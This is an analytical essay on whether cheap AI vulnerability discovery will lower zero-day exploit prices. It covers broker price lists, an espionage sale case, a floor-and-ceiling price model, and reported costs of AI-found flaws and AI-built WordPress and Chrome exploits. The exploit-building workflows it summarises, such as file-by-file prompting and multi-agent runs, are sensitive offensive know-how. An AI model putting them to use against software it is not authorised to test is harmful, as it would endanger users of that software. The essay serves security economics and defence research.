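# Will cheap AI vulnerability discovery collapse the price of zero-day exploits?

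## What a zero-day exploit is and how its price is set

A zero-day exploit is code that breaks into a phone, browser or server through a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Because no fix exists, the exploit works even on a device with every update installed. Governments, spyware companies and criminals buy zero-day exploits, and the best ones have advertised prices of several million dollars. AI systems can now find many software flaws for a few dollars each. Some people in the trade expect this to collapse the price of attacks in general, while others expect it to collapse only the price of easy ones. Much of the disagreement is about what buyers are paying for, which is rarely the flaw alone.

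A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner forbids, and an exploit is working code that uses the flaw. For example, a messaging app might preview each photo it receives by setting aside as much memory as the size listed in the file, then reading in the image. If the programmer forgot to check that the image fits, the extra data in a file larger than its listed size will spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who crafts that data carefully can take control of the app. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the doctored photo is the exploit.

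On a modern phone, the doctored photo only gets the attacker into the app that opens it. That app runs in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which it cannot read other apps' data, so the attacker needs a second exploit to get out and often a third to take over the core of the operating system. A series of exploits that together get past every layer of protection is called an exploit chain. If the photo's preview sets off the chain before the phone's owner touches anything, the chain is "zero-click", the most expensive kind. Makers also add mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. For example, a phone can shuffle the layout of memory so that the attacker cannot tell where the spill will land.

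The vulnerability is a zero-day while the app's maker is unaware of the missing check. Once the maker discloses or patches it, it becomes an n-day, which remains open only on phones without the update. The attacker's code may be the same as before, but it is now worth far less.

The sellers are mostly independent researchers and small specialist firms. Some sell directly to governments, while others go through brokers, companies that buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments and their contractors. Brokers may also refine what they buy into a finished product, according to ForkLog's overview *The zero-day market*. In *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), Casey Ellis, founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, lists a former broker's terms: a commission of 15 to 17%, no advance, a first payment once the buyer has confirmed that the exploit works, and the rest over three to six months.

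Buyers want different things from an exploit. An intelligence agency may want one chain that keeps working for years against a handful of people. A spyware company spreads the cost of a chain over many client governments. A ransomware gang only needs a way into a network and will use a stolen password or an n-day if that works as well. Criminal forums serve such customers at much lower asking prices. Software makers also buy, through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting vulnerabilities so that the maker can fix them. Apple's bounty reaches $2 million for a full chain. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities to get them fixed, ordinarily pays between $500 and $150,000, according to ForkLog. Brokers offer more partly to buy the seller's silence, since an exploit keeps its value only while the software maker doesn't know about the vulnerability.

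### What brokers advertise

Three brokers have published offers that outsiders can compare: Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, Operation Zero in St Petersburg, and Zerodium, which Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015. Each posted price is the maximum the broker offers for a flawless submission.

Zerodium raised its top iPhone payment from $1.5 million to $2 million in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*. It raised its Android offer to $2.5 million that September. The September date comes from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation by AI agents that gets some other dates wrong. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* also gives $2.5 million as Zerodium's last known price. Other companies later made larger offers. Crowdfense offered $30 million for Android, iOS and browser exploits, according to SecurityWeek's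 *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and Operation Zero offered $20 million for Android and iOS exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*.

| Date | Broker | Target | Posted maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, remote, zero-click | $2 million | SecurityWeek |
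| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android, full chain | $3 million | SecurityWeek |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click chain | $2.5 million | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, full chain | $20 million (previously $200,000) | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click chain by SMS or MMS | $9 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | SecurityWeek, TrendAI |
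| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android, zero-click chain | $5 million | SecurityWeek |

Crowdfense's price list is the only one whose recent contents are known. TrendAI, the business-security arm of Trend Micro, checked it on 4 April 2026 and found the same prices for iPhone, Android, Chrome and Safari exploits as in 2024. TrendAI's copy omits the $9 million item, so it is unclear whether that offer still stands. Zerodium advertises no prices. It replaced its website in January 2025 with a single page containing an encryption key, according to an encyclopedia article hosted by PrivacyTools. The same article cites a May 2024 report that the company had already been absent for some time. ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline to richer rivals and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened how long the exploits it bought kept working.

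Operation Zero's current offer is unclear. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that the company cut its offer from $20 million to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the news story it links for the cut appears, judging by the link, to be about a new startup offering $20 million. The United States sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, and also sanctioned a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

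The one price list that outsiders can follow did not change between 2024 and April 2026, while AI became a serious means of finding vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence that prices held, because it does not cover anything after April and brokers do not keep their lists current. When Operation Zero made its $20 million offer, its chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed. Crowdfense's list stayed at $3 million for about five years and then more than doubled.

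Exploit prices vary widely even within a single buyer's list. TrendAI found Crowdfense offering up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, $100,000 for one that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, and $50,000 for one that takes over a D-Link or Netgear router. AI may not affect such different prices in the same way, or even move them in the same direction.

### What Peter Williams was paid

Real sales rarely become public. The best-documented recent case is that of Peter Williams, an Australian who became general manager of Trenchant, a contractor that sells exploits only to the US government and selected allies. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole products from Trenchant and sold them to Operation Zero. The Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists eight stolen trade secrets and seeks forfeiture of $1.3 million. The department's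 February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, gives the value of the contracts as up to $4 million and the amount Williams received as $1.3 million.

Dividing the $1.3 million Williams received by eight gives about $162,000 per exploit, but this figure is not comparable to the $20 million offer. The offer was for a complete phone chain, whereas the court papers describe what Williams sold as exploit "components". The $1.3 million is also what had arrived by the time investigators stopped the sales, not the agreed price. Ellis nevertheless uses the two figures to measure how far posted and paid prices diverge, and *Confirmed Historical Prices* calls their ratio of more than 120 to 1 the most important number in the market.

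Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports the contract terms from the statement of facts that accompanied the guilty plea. Williams signed a separate contract for each product. The first, in April 2022, was for about $240,000. One in December 2023 was for $2 million, which the court document describes as "consistent with a public bug bounty" the buyer had advertised that September. One in June 2025 was for $500,000, split into a bulk payment of $300,000 and two further payments of $100,000 each. If all the contracts came to about $4 million, the other five averaged roughly $250,000.

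In at least one case, then, the agreed price matched the posted one. But Williams collected only about a third of what the contracts promised. Operation Zero paid a first sum once it had confirmed that the code worked, and owed the rest only if the code kept working. The court papers do not explain why so much remained unpaid. Some exploits may have stopped working early, and some instalments may not have come due before Williams confessed in August 2025. Stolen exploits sold under a false name may also fetch less than legitimate ones. Williams told the FBI that Trenchant lost about $35 million on at least two of the products, many times what Operation Zero paid for all eight.

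The case therefore gives no clear discount to apply to posted prices, but it does show that part of a headline price can depend on how long the exploit keeps working. If exploits stopped working sooner, sellers would lose instalments first, and the posted price could stay the same.

### The seller's floor and the buyer's ceiling

A simple model makes the parts of the price explicit. Let C be the cost of one attempt to produce a working exploit, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and M the cost of upkeep. A seller needs on average 1/p attempts for each success, so the lowest price that covers costs is

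floor = C / p + M

In a hypothetical case, a team that spends $100,000 on each attempt and succeeds one time in five spends an average of $500,000 per exploit, not counting upkeep. Doubling the success rate would save as much as halving the cost of each attempt.

Upkeep is easy to overlook because it starts after the exploit is finished, a point Ellis paraphrases from Mark Dowd, an exploit developer whose firm Azimuth Security later became part of Trenchant. Any update to the target may accidentally break the exploit, for example by rearranging memory or adding a mitigation, so someone has to check and repair the code. For the best-protected targets, Ellis writes, upkeep overtakes the combined cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit within 12 to 18 months. He cites no financial accounts to support this, and firms in this business do not publish any. But buyers do pay for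 upkeep separately. In one contract, Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Ellis uses a much higher figure as an illustration, $200,000 a month for a $7 million exploit chain. At that rate, upkeep would exceed the purchase price in just under three years.

On the other side of the deal, let V be what a year of access is worth to the buyer, L the number of years the exploit can be expected to last, and S the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same access over the same time. The most a sensible buyer will pay is

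ceiling = V × L, or S if S is lower

Cheaper ways to get the same information often limit what buyers will pay for a zero-day. Ellis cites leaked files and a US indictment showing that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. A client who wants one official's email has no reason to pay millions for an exploit that breaks into the official's phone. Stolen passwords, exploits for already disclosed flaws (n-days), bribed insiders and intercepted phone traffic limit the price in the same way. Yet Crowdfense raised its offers for phone exploits in 2024, when all of these alternatives were available. Ellis concedes that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers care only about the result. The increase suggests that, for some targets, no alternative gives the same access.

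If the floor is above the ceiling, there is no sale. Otherwise, the price falls somewhere between them. It is closer to the floor when several sellers have similar exploits, and closer to the ceiling when several buyers compete for the only working chain.

### How long an exploit lasts

The usual starting point for L is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of zero-days that their holders had kept secret. The study put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years (Ellis calls this a median) and the rate of rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same vulnerability, at 5.7% a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a much higher estimate of the rediscovery rate in *Taking Stock*. They counted duplicates in public disclosure records, and the revised version that Ellis cites gives 12.7%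 a year overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

Both could be right about different sets of vulnerabilities. Those reported to software makers probably include many that are easy to find, and so easy to find twice, while a stockpile may hold more unusual ones. But no outsider has measured today's stockpiles, and Ellis thinks RAND's figures almost certainly overstate how long exploits last in 2026.

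Suppose that access to some target is worth $1 million a year and no substitute is cheaper. At RAND's average life of 6.9 years, the ceiling is $6.9 million. If exploits last only a quarter as long, L falls to about 1.7 years and the ceiling to about $1.7 million, even though exploits are no cheaper to produce. A buyer who pays the ceiling still pays $1 million for each year of access, but needs four exploits in a row to cover the time that one used to cover. The price per exploit has fallen by three quarters, while the buyer's total spending is unchanged.

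How much extra rediscovery would that take? Treat an exploit's risk of dying as constant, so that its expected life is one divided by the yearly rate of death. A life of 6.9 years then means a death rate of 14.5% a year. Rediscovery accounts for 5.7 points of this if every second finder gets the flaw fixed, and ordinary updates and other causes for the remaining 8.8. Holding those other causes still and changing only rediscovery gives:

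| Rediscovery per year | Expected life | Ceiling at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6.9 years | $6.9 million |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | 4.7 years | $4.7 million |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 3.3 years | $3.3 million |
| 49% (needed for a fourfold faster death) | 1.7 years | $1.7 million |

Even the Android rate only halves the ceiling. For rediscovery alone to cut it to a quarter, the rate would have to rise to more than eight times RAND's figure. The assumptions behind these estimates could err in either direction. A rival spy agency that finds the same flaw may keep it secret, leaving the exploit usable. But Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries for Chrome and Android came within a year, so the risk is greatest when the exploit is new and the buyer has just paid for it, which makes payment by instalment a natural response.

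A shorter life can also prevent a sale. If the exploit in the example costs $2 million to produce, a seller could once make a large profit on it, but now that the buyer will pay at most $1.7 million, the seller would lose money and stops making it. (Upkeep over a shorter life costs less, which slightly reduces the loss.) A buyer who values the same access at $3 million a year would still pay up to about $5.2 million, which is enough to get the exploit made. The market then shrinks to the buyers who value access most, and the average price they pay could rise while the number of sales falls.

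AI could change almost every term in the model. It could lower C by making flaws cheaper to find, and raise p by turning more of them into working exploits. M could go either way, since AI can help repair a broken exploit but can also help the software's maker ship the updates that break it. L shrinks if more people find the same flaws and makers patch them sooner. S falls if AI makes n-days or stolen passwords easier to use. Only V, the value of knowing what is on a particular phone, depends mainly on things outside the software. A lower C or a higher p can make a year of access cheaper, but a shorter L lowers only the price of each exploit, not the price of a year of access.

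## What it costs to find a vulnerability with AI

In the model above, C is what a seller spends on one attempt at a working exploit, starting with the search for a flaw. AI has sharply cut the cost of that search, but published figures still range from $4 to tens of thousands of dollars, mostly because they measure different things.

### Two earlier waves of automation

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, which it called the first all-machine hacking tournament (DARPA, 2016). Seven computers attacked and patched programs that the organisers had written for the contest, on a stripped-down operating system. Supporters predicted that machines would soon find and repair flaws faster than people could exploit them. The winner, Mayhem, then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. Real browsers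 and phones were far more complicated than the contest's programs, and exploits for them did not become cheap, with Zerodium raising its top offer for an iPhone exploit less than three years later.

Fuzzing had a more lasting effect. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Free fuzzers such as AFL, released in 2013, made crashes cheap to produce, and Google has run fuzzers on important open-source projects since 2016. But the returns diminish quickly. Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk tested almost 300 open-source programs for *Fuzzing* (2020) and showed that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time, but finding each additional flaw in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

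The reason is that some flaws are far harder to hit than others. Suppose a fuzzer triggers one flaw once in every 1,000 inputs, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. Doubling the machines then adds only one more flaw per day of fuzzing, and finding ten more takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many machines. This applies to one search method at a time, because how hard a flaw is to find depends on the method. A different method may quickly find a flaw that a fuzzer would almost never hit.

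Finding flaws helps defenders more when there are few to find. In 2014 the security expert Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy up vulnerabilities at ten times any rival's bid and publish them all. He recognised that this works only if vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each one found noticeably reduces the stock; otherwise the government would keep paying forever. Evidence from before AI was mixed. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found in *Milk or Wine* (2006) that reports of flaws in the original code of the OpenBSD operating system became rarer over seven and a half years, which suggests a shrinking stock. But RAND's low rediscovery rate suggests a large stock, since two searchers seldom found the same flaw.

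If flaws are sparse, defenders with AI could find and fix most of them, making the remaining exploits more expensive. If flaws are dense, exploits could get cheaper, because attackers with AI can keep finding new flaws cheaply and fixing one flaw seldom disables someone else's exploit.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to August 2025 and used real software. According to DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), the organisers planted new vulnerabilities in copies of open-source projects so that no language model could have seen the flaws in training. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of C and Java code without human help. Points depended mainly on patching quickly and judging bug reports accurately.

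In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). (DARPA first gave the planted total as 70, and some of its pages still do.) They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, including one that the project's maintainers were already fixing. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities.

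DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one success, which could be a proof that a vulnerability exists, a patch, a correct assessment of a bug report, or a bundle of these. One vulnerability could therefore account for several tasks. The same presentation puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities, planted and real, though seven teams were paying to search the same code.

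Neither figure is a market price, and both leave out the two years the teams spent building their systems. Ellis points out that the top three teams were all elite security researchers. A contest entry only had to trigger an error, while an exploit buyer pays for reliable control of a device and for secrecy. DARPA paid much more for results in real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000 in bonus prizes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That comes to $10,000 per vulnerability, about 65 times the cost per task, although the money also rewarded getting the flaws fixed.

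### Big Sleep and the SQLite case

Google first used language models to improve fuzzing. A fuzzer needs a small program, called a harness, to pass its inputs to the code under test, and language models can write many more harnesses than people have time to write. Google (2024) reports that by November 2024 this approach had uncovered a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google DeepMind and Google's Project Zero research team, reads the code instead. Google Project Zero (2024) describes the first real vulnerability it found, in the database engine SQLite. The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. This narrows the search, because programmers often repeat a mistake. The agent formed a hypothesis, browsed the source code and ran test queries in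 a debugger. When its first test failed because an extension was missing, it switched to an available table type. It eventually crashed the program with a one-line query.

The flaw was a missing check for −1, which SQLite used as a special marker in a field that otherwise held a column number. One function treated the marker as an ordinary number and wrote to the wrong place in memory. The researchers then fuzzed the same program for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. A fuzzer usually keeps inputs that reach new code, but harmless queries also reached the faulty line, so the fuzzer had little to guide it. Still, the researchers thought at the time that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep.

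In July 2025 Google announced that it had used Big Sleep to find a flaw that attackers were preparing to exploit. Its threat analysts had seen signs of a zero-day but could not tell which vulnerability it used. They passed on what they had, and colleagues used Big Sleep to isolate a vulnerability in SQLite, now called CVE-2025-6965, a Google spokesperson told The Record. The flaw was fixed before the attackers could use it, so the exploit's life, L in the model, fell to zero. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) record credits a Google analyst, Vlad Stolyarov, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google did not disclose the analysts' clues, so outsiders cannot tell how far they had narrowed the search.

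Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Big Sleep's first public list, in 2025, had 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep and CodeMender, a tool that writes fixes, check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours and stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. A separate agent searched Chrome's existing code and found a way out of the browser's sandbox that had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

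### What Anthropic and OpenAI have found

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In spring 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla used Mythos to find over 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic also searched open-source software itself with Mythos and other Claude models. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) gives for that search:

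| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without the outside check. It says human review is the slowest step in reporting, and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. An attacker who already had an exploit for one of the roughly 4,500 unpatched flaws could keep using it, though probably not for long.

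The 94.2% also somewhat overstates the models' accuracy, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker cannot normally reach the code. Severity is even less certain. According to Anthropic, by May reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62.4%. VulnCheck, a security company that examined the programme's results, describes one batch that included three false positives, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability. In June, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" because almost nothing had been patched and Anthropic withheld the details. The number of patches has grown since, and Anthropic now publishes a ledger of cryptographic fingerprints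 that outsiders can use to check each finding once its details are public.

OpenAI announced a comparable agent, Aardvark, in October 2025. The company reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects, and that ten of its discoveries in open-source software had received official identifiers. The 92% covers only flaws that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how many unknown ones remain.

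Comparing two searches can help estimate how many flaws remain. If two independent searchers each find 100 flaws in a program and 20 are the same, the program probably holds about 100 × 100 / 20 = 500 flaws of the kind they can find. A smaller overlap would imply a larger total. Fort, speaking for AISLE, a company with a competing AI system, reports finding zero-days in code that Mythos had already searched. This code included FreeBSD, an operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Chrome's rising count of fixes also gives no sign yet that flaws are running out. Both favour the view that vulnerabilities are dense, though Fort has a product to promote and Chrome's count partly reflects Google's increased searching.

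The estimate assumes that searchers work independently, but two people who run the same model with similar instructions will tend to find the same flaws first. AI could therefore raise the rediscovery rate and shorten the life of exploits, even in software with many flaws.

### From $350 to $4

The steepest fall in cost was in a test by Xint, the security product of Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes testing whether publicly available models could find a critical vulnerability in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The vulnerability was not in the models' training data. Eight months before publication, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. Models could not find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July, and a run in September took 13 minutes and cost $4.24.

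Xint's result comes from only one bug, and the testers knew there was something to find. Xint also sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers think attacks are getting cheap. Results on other bugs vary. PentesterLab (2026) reports that an autonomous agent failed to find an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program, in almost 12 hours. A broader test by the security company Forescout supports the direction of Xint's result, though not its size. None of the models Forescout tried failed basic vulnerability research, whereas 55% had failed a year earlier.

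Searching a large program for unknown flaws costs much more than $4. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and get only unhelpful findings. (Trail of Bits gives away a rival tool.) Someone also has to check what the model reports. If each report costs r to generate and k to check, and a share v of the reports are valid, then

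cost per confirmed flaw = (r + k) / v

Suppose a report costs $4 to generate and $50 to check, which is 15 minutes of an expert's time at $200 an hour. If one report in twenty is valid, each confirmed flaw costs $1,080. If 94% are valid, as in Anthropic's reviews, each costs about $57. Making the model free would save only $80 per confirmed flaw in the first case, so reducing false reports saves far more than cheaper computing. Attackers can sometimes avoid paying an expert, because they can test an exploit on their own copy of the software. The auditing firm zkSecurity argues in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* that ten failures do not matter to an attacker if the eleventh attempt succeeds.

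### Expert attention

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that the scarce input was elite attention, not computing. That shortage, he says, has protected most software as much as good engineering has. The best researchers would spend months learning how a browser lays out fonts in memory, because browser exploits are valuable and prestigious. They ignored routers, printers and hospital systems, which were easier to break into but paid less. An AI agent already has extensive information about all of these and can work on them without losing interest, so Ptacek estimates that the price of elite attention is now close to zero.

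Ptacek's main example is a short script run by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. It goes through a project file by file, each time asking Claude to find an exploitable vulnerability starting from that file, so that each attempt takes a different path through the code. A second round asks Claude to verify each report. Ptacek writes that almost all the reports that pass this check are real, and that Anthropic's team had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities.

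Ptacek is describing an opportunity cost. An expert who could earn a large sum from a Chrome exploit had no reason to spend the same months on a router exploit that Crowdfense prices at $50,000. AI agents can search both products at once, so work on the router doesn't take time away from Chrome. If he is right, supply should increase most for neglected products, many of which also receive updates slowly. Ptacek worries less about Chrome, iOS and Android, which have well-funded security teams and update themselves.

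None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disagreed with the direction of this forecast, but two doubted how far it would go. One, at a large software company, expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find. The other expected agents to produce variations on published techniques, but was unsure whether they could reproduce the many that experts have never written down. If these doubts are right, AI has made ordinary flaws cheap to find, but the skills behind the highest-priced exploits are still expensive.

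### What the flood did to bug bounties

Bug bounties were the first market to receive vulnerabilities found by AI in bulk. In June 2025 XBOW, a startup whose AI tests web applications, reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. By its own account, it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. By then, companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws, accepted about 300 more for repair, and marked roughly 200 reports as duplicates. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, but many later users of AI didn't review theirs.

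In March 2026, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already suspended their paid bounty in January for the same reason, and Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its own in April. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in October Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid.

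These closures are weak evidence about the value of a real vulnerability. A false report is easy to send but takes a maintainer time to disprove, so a bounty can become unsustainable even if the price of valid flaws stays the same. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source projects, provides better evidence. It paused because AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than projects could repair them, according to HackerOne's statement in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a system for running web applications, lost its bounty funding as a result. It still accepts reports but pays nothing for them, even when they are valid.

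In May 2026 Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and announced lower payouts for Chrome, according to the news report behind ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Google still expected its total payouts to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and Google now asks researchers for flaws that its own tools do not find. Its in-house AI has become the cheap substitute, S in the model, which limits what Google will pay outsiders for an ordinary Chrome bug. A spy agency can run the same kind of search, but it still has to turn what it finds into a working exploit.

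## What it costs to build a reliable exploit

Turning a flaw into a working exploit has usually cost much more than finding it. In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, to exploit each of the flaws it had reported to Mozilla. Success meant reading and writing a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic concluded that finding the flaws was about ten times cheaper than exploiting them. Later models have done much better, but the cost of an exploit still depends heavily on how well its target is protected.

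### Why a flaw is not yet an exploit

A doctored photo that makes an app write into neighbouring memory will usually just crash it. To take control, the attacker must overwrite something useful, and software makers have spent two decades making that harder. Esage (2026), in *chrome exploit mitigations*, names three Chrome-specific protections that were obstacles during several weeks of full-time work on the browser. One makes it harder to misuse memory that the program has already released, and another keeps different kinds of data apart. The third, the V8 sandbox, confines the damage when an attacker corrupts the memory of Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. The operating system enforces a second sandbox around all of these. An attacker generally needs one flaw to corrupt V8's memory, another to escape the V8 sandbox and a third to escape the outer one.

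Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory flaws by checking that data fits before writing it, but they do not prevent logic errors, such as carrying out a request the program should have refused.

Each added stage also makes a chain more likely to fail. If each of three stages works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 73% of the time (0.9³). For a five-stage chain to work 95% of the time, each stage has to work about 99% of the time. Spy agencies care about reliability because a crash can alert the target. Bounty programmes accept less reliable exploits. In 2025 Google paid $250,000 for a Chrome sandbox escape that worked 70 to 80% of the time, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*.

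### WordPress for $25

WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, has fewer layers to get through. It is written in PHP, which manages memory automatically, so an attacker can often take over a site through logic errors alone.

Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, produced the best-known AI-built exploit for WordPress. According to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), Kues adapted a prompt that OpenAI had used to solve a mathematical conjecture. He told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra that WordPress contained a flaw and asked for at least six hours of work by up to four agents. The model found a way for a stranger to read a site's database. Kues asked whether this could lead to full control, and about four hours later the model had an exploit that created a new administrator account. The whole job took just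 over ten hours. Kues spent the next day working out what the model had done and writing a report for WordPress.

The $25 is half a week's share of a $200 subscription. Metered use of the same model costs more. The security company Hacktron spent $1,597 on a three-day run, or about $22 an hour, according to its co-founder, Mohan Pedhapati, in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*. At that rate, ten hours would cost about $220. The $25 also excludes failed attempts. But even if a seller paid $220 per attempt and succeeded one time in a hundred, each exploit would cost only $22,000.

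The $500,000 is harder to support. It appears only in the article's title, and Kues names no broker. Zerodium temporarily raised its offer for such exploits from the usual $100,000 to $300,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offering $300,000 for WordPress Exploits*. Paganini (2021), in *Zerodium will pay $300K for WordPress RCE exploits*, dates the increase to April 2021 and says the exploit had to work on the latest version of WordPress with no plugins, no login and no action by a user. Kues's exploit appears to meet these conditions, but Zerodium no longer advertises prices. In May 2026 someone was asking $105,000 for a similar exploit, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), though the seller may not have had one.

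Kues could therefore plausibly have sold the exploit for $100,000 to $300,000. The flaw's rarity might have pushed the price higher, since Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core in nearly a decade. Even $100,000 would have been several times what the exploit cost to produce.

### Three attacks on Chrome

Three security companies have published accounts of building Chrome exploits with AI in 2026. Their costs are hard to compare because they attacked different versions of the browser and got through different numbers of layers of its defenses.

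| | Hacktron | Calif | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chrome 138 inside the chat app Discord, nine major versions out of date | Chrome on Windows | Chrome Beta on Windows |
| Flaws | Two, already fixed in newer versions | Five, new | Three, new |
| How far it got | Out of the V8 sandbox; no outer sandbox to cross | Into Chrome's graphics process, which is still restricted | Out of both sandboxes |
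| Time | One week | Three months, part-time | Six days, after months of earlier work |
| Money | $2,283 in AI charges | $117,000 in rewards | About $40,000 in AI charges; $250,000 reward |

Hacktron had the easiest target, Discord, which displays its pages with a built-in copy of Chrome and ran its main window without the outer sandbox. Pedhapati asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work from flaws that Google had already fixed, so the $2,283 model cost doesn't include finding new ones. Even then, 27 approaches failed before one worked, and Pedhapati eventually had to choose which flaw to use. Pedhapati spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. At $200 an hour, that time would cost $4,000, more than the model did. An attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

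Three months later, Pedhapati set a similar task on a much newer version, Chrome 149, in the $1,597 run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The model again started from published fixes, and the task did not include escaping the outer sandbox. Computing cost only 30% less than before, but steering fell from 20 hours to "limited nudges". Pedhapati stopped two other models, Grok 4.5 and the Medium version of GPT-5.6 Sol, after they got stuck. A team that picks the wrong model can therefore use days of computing without producing an exploit.

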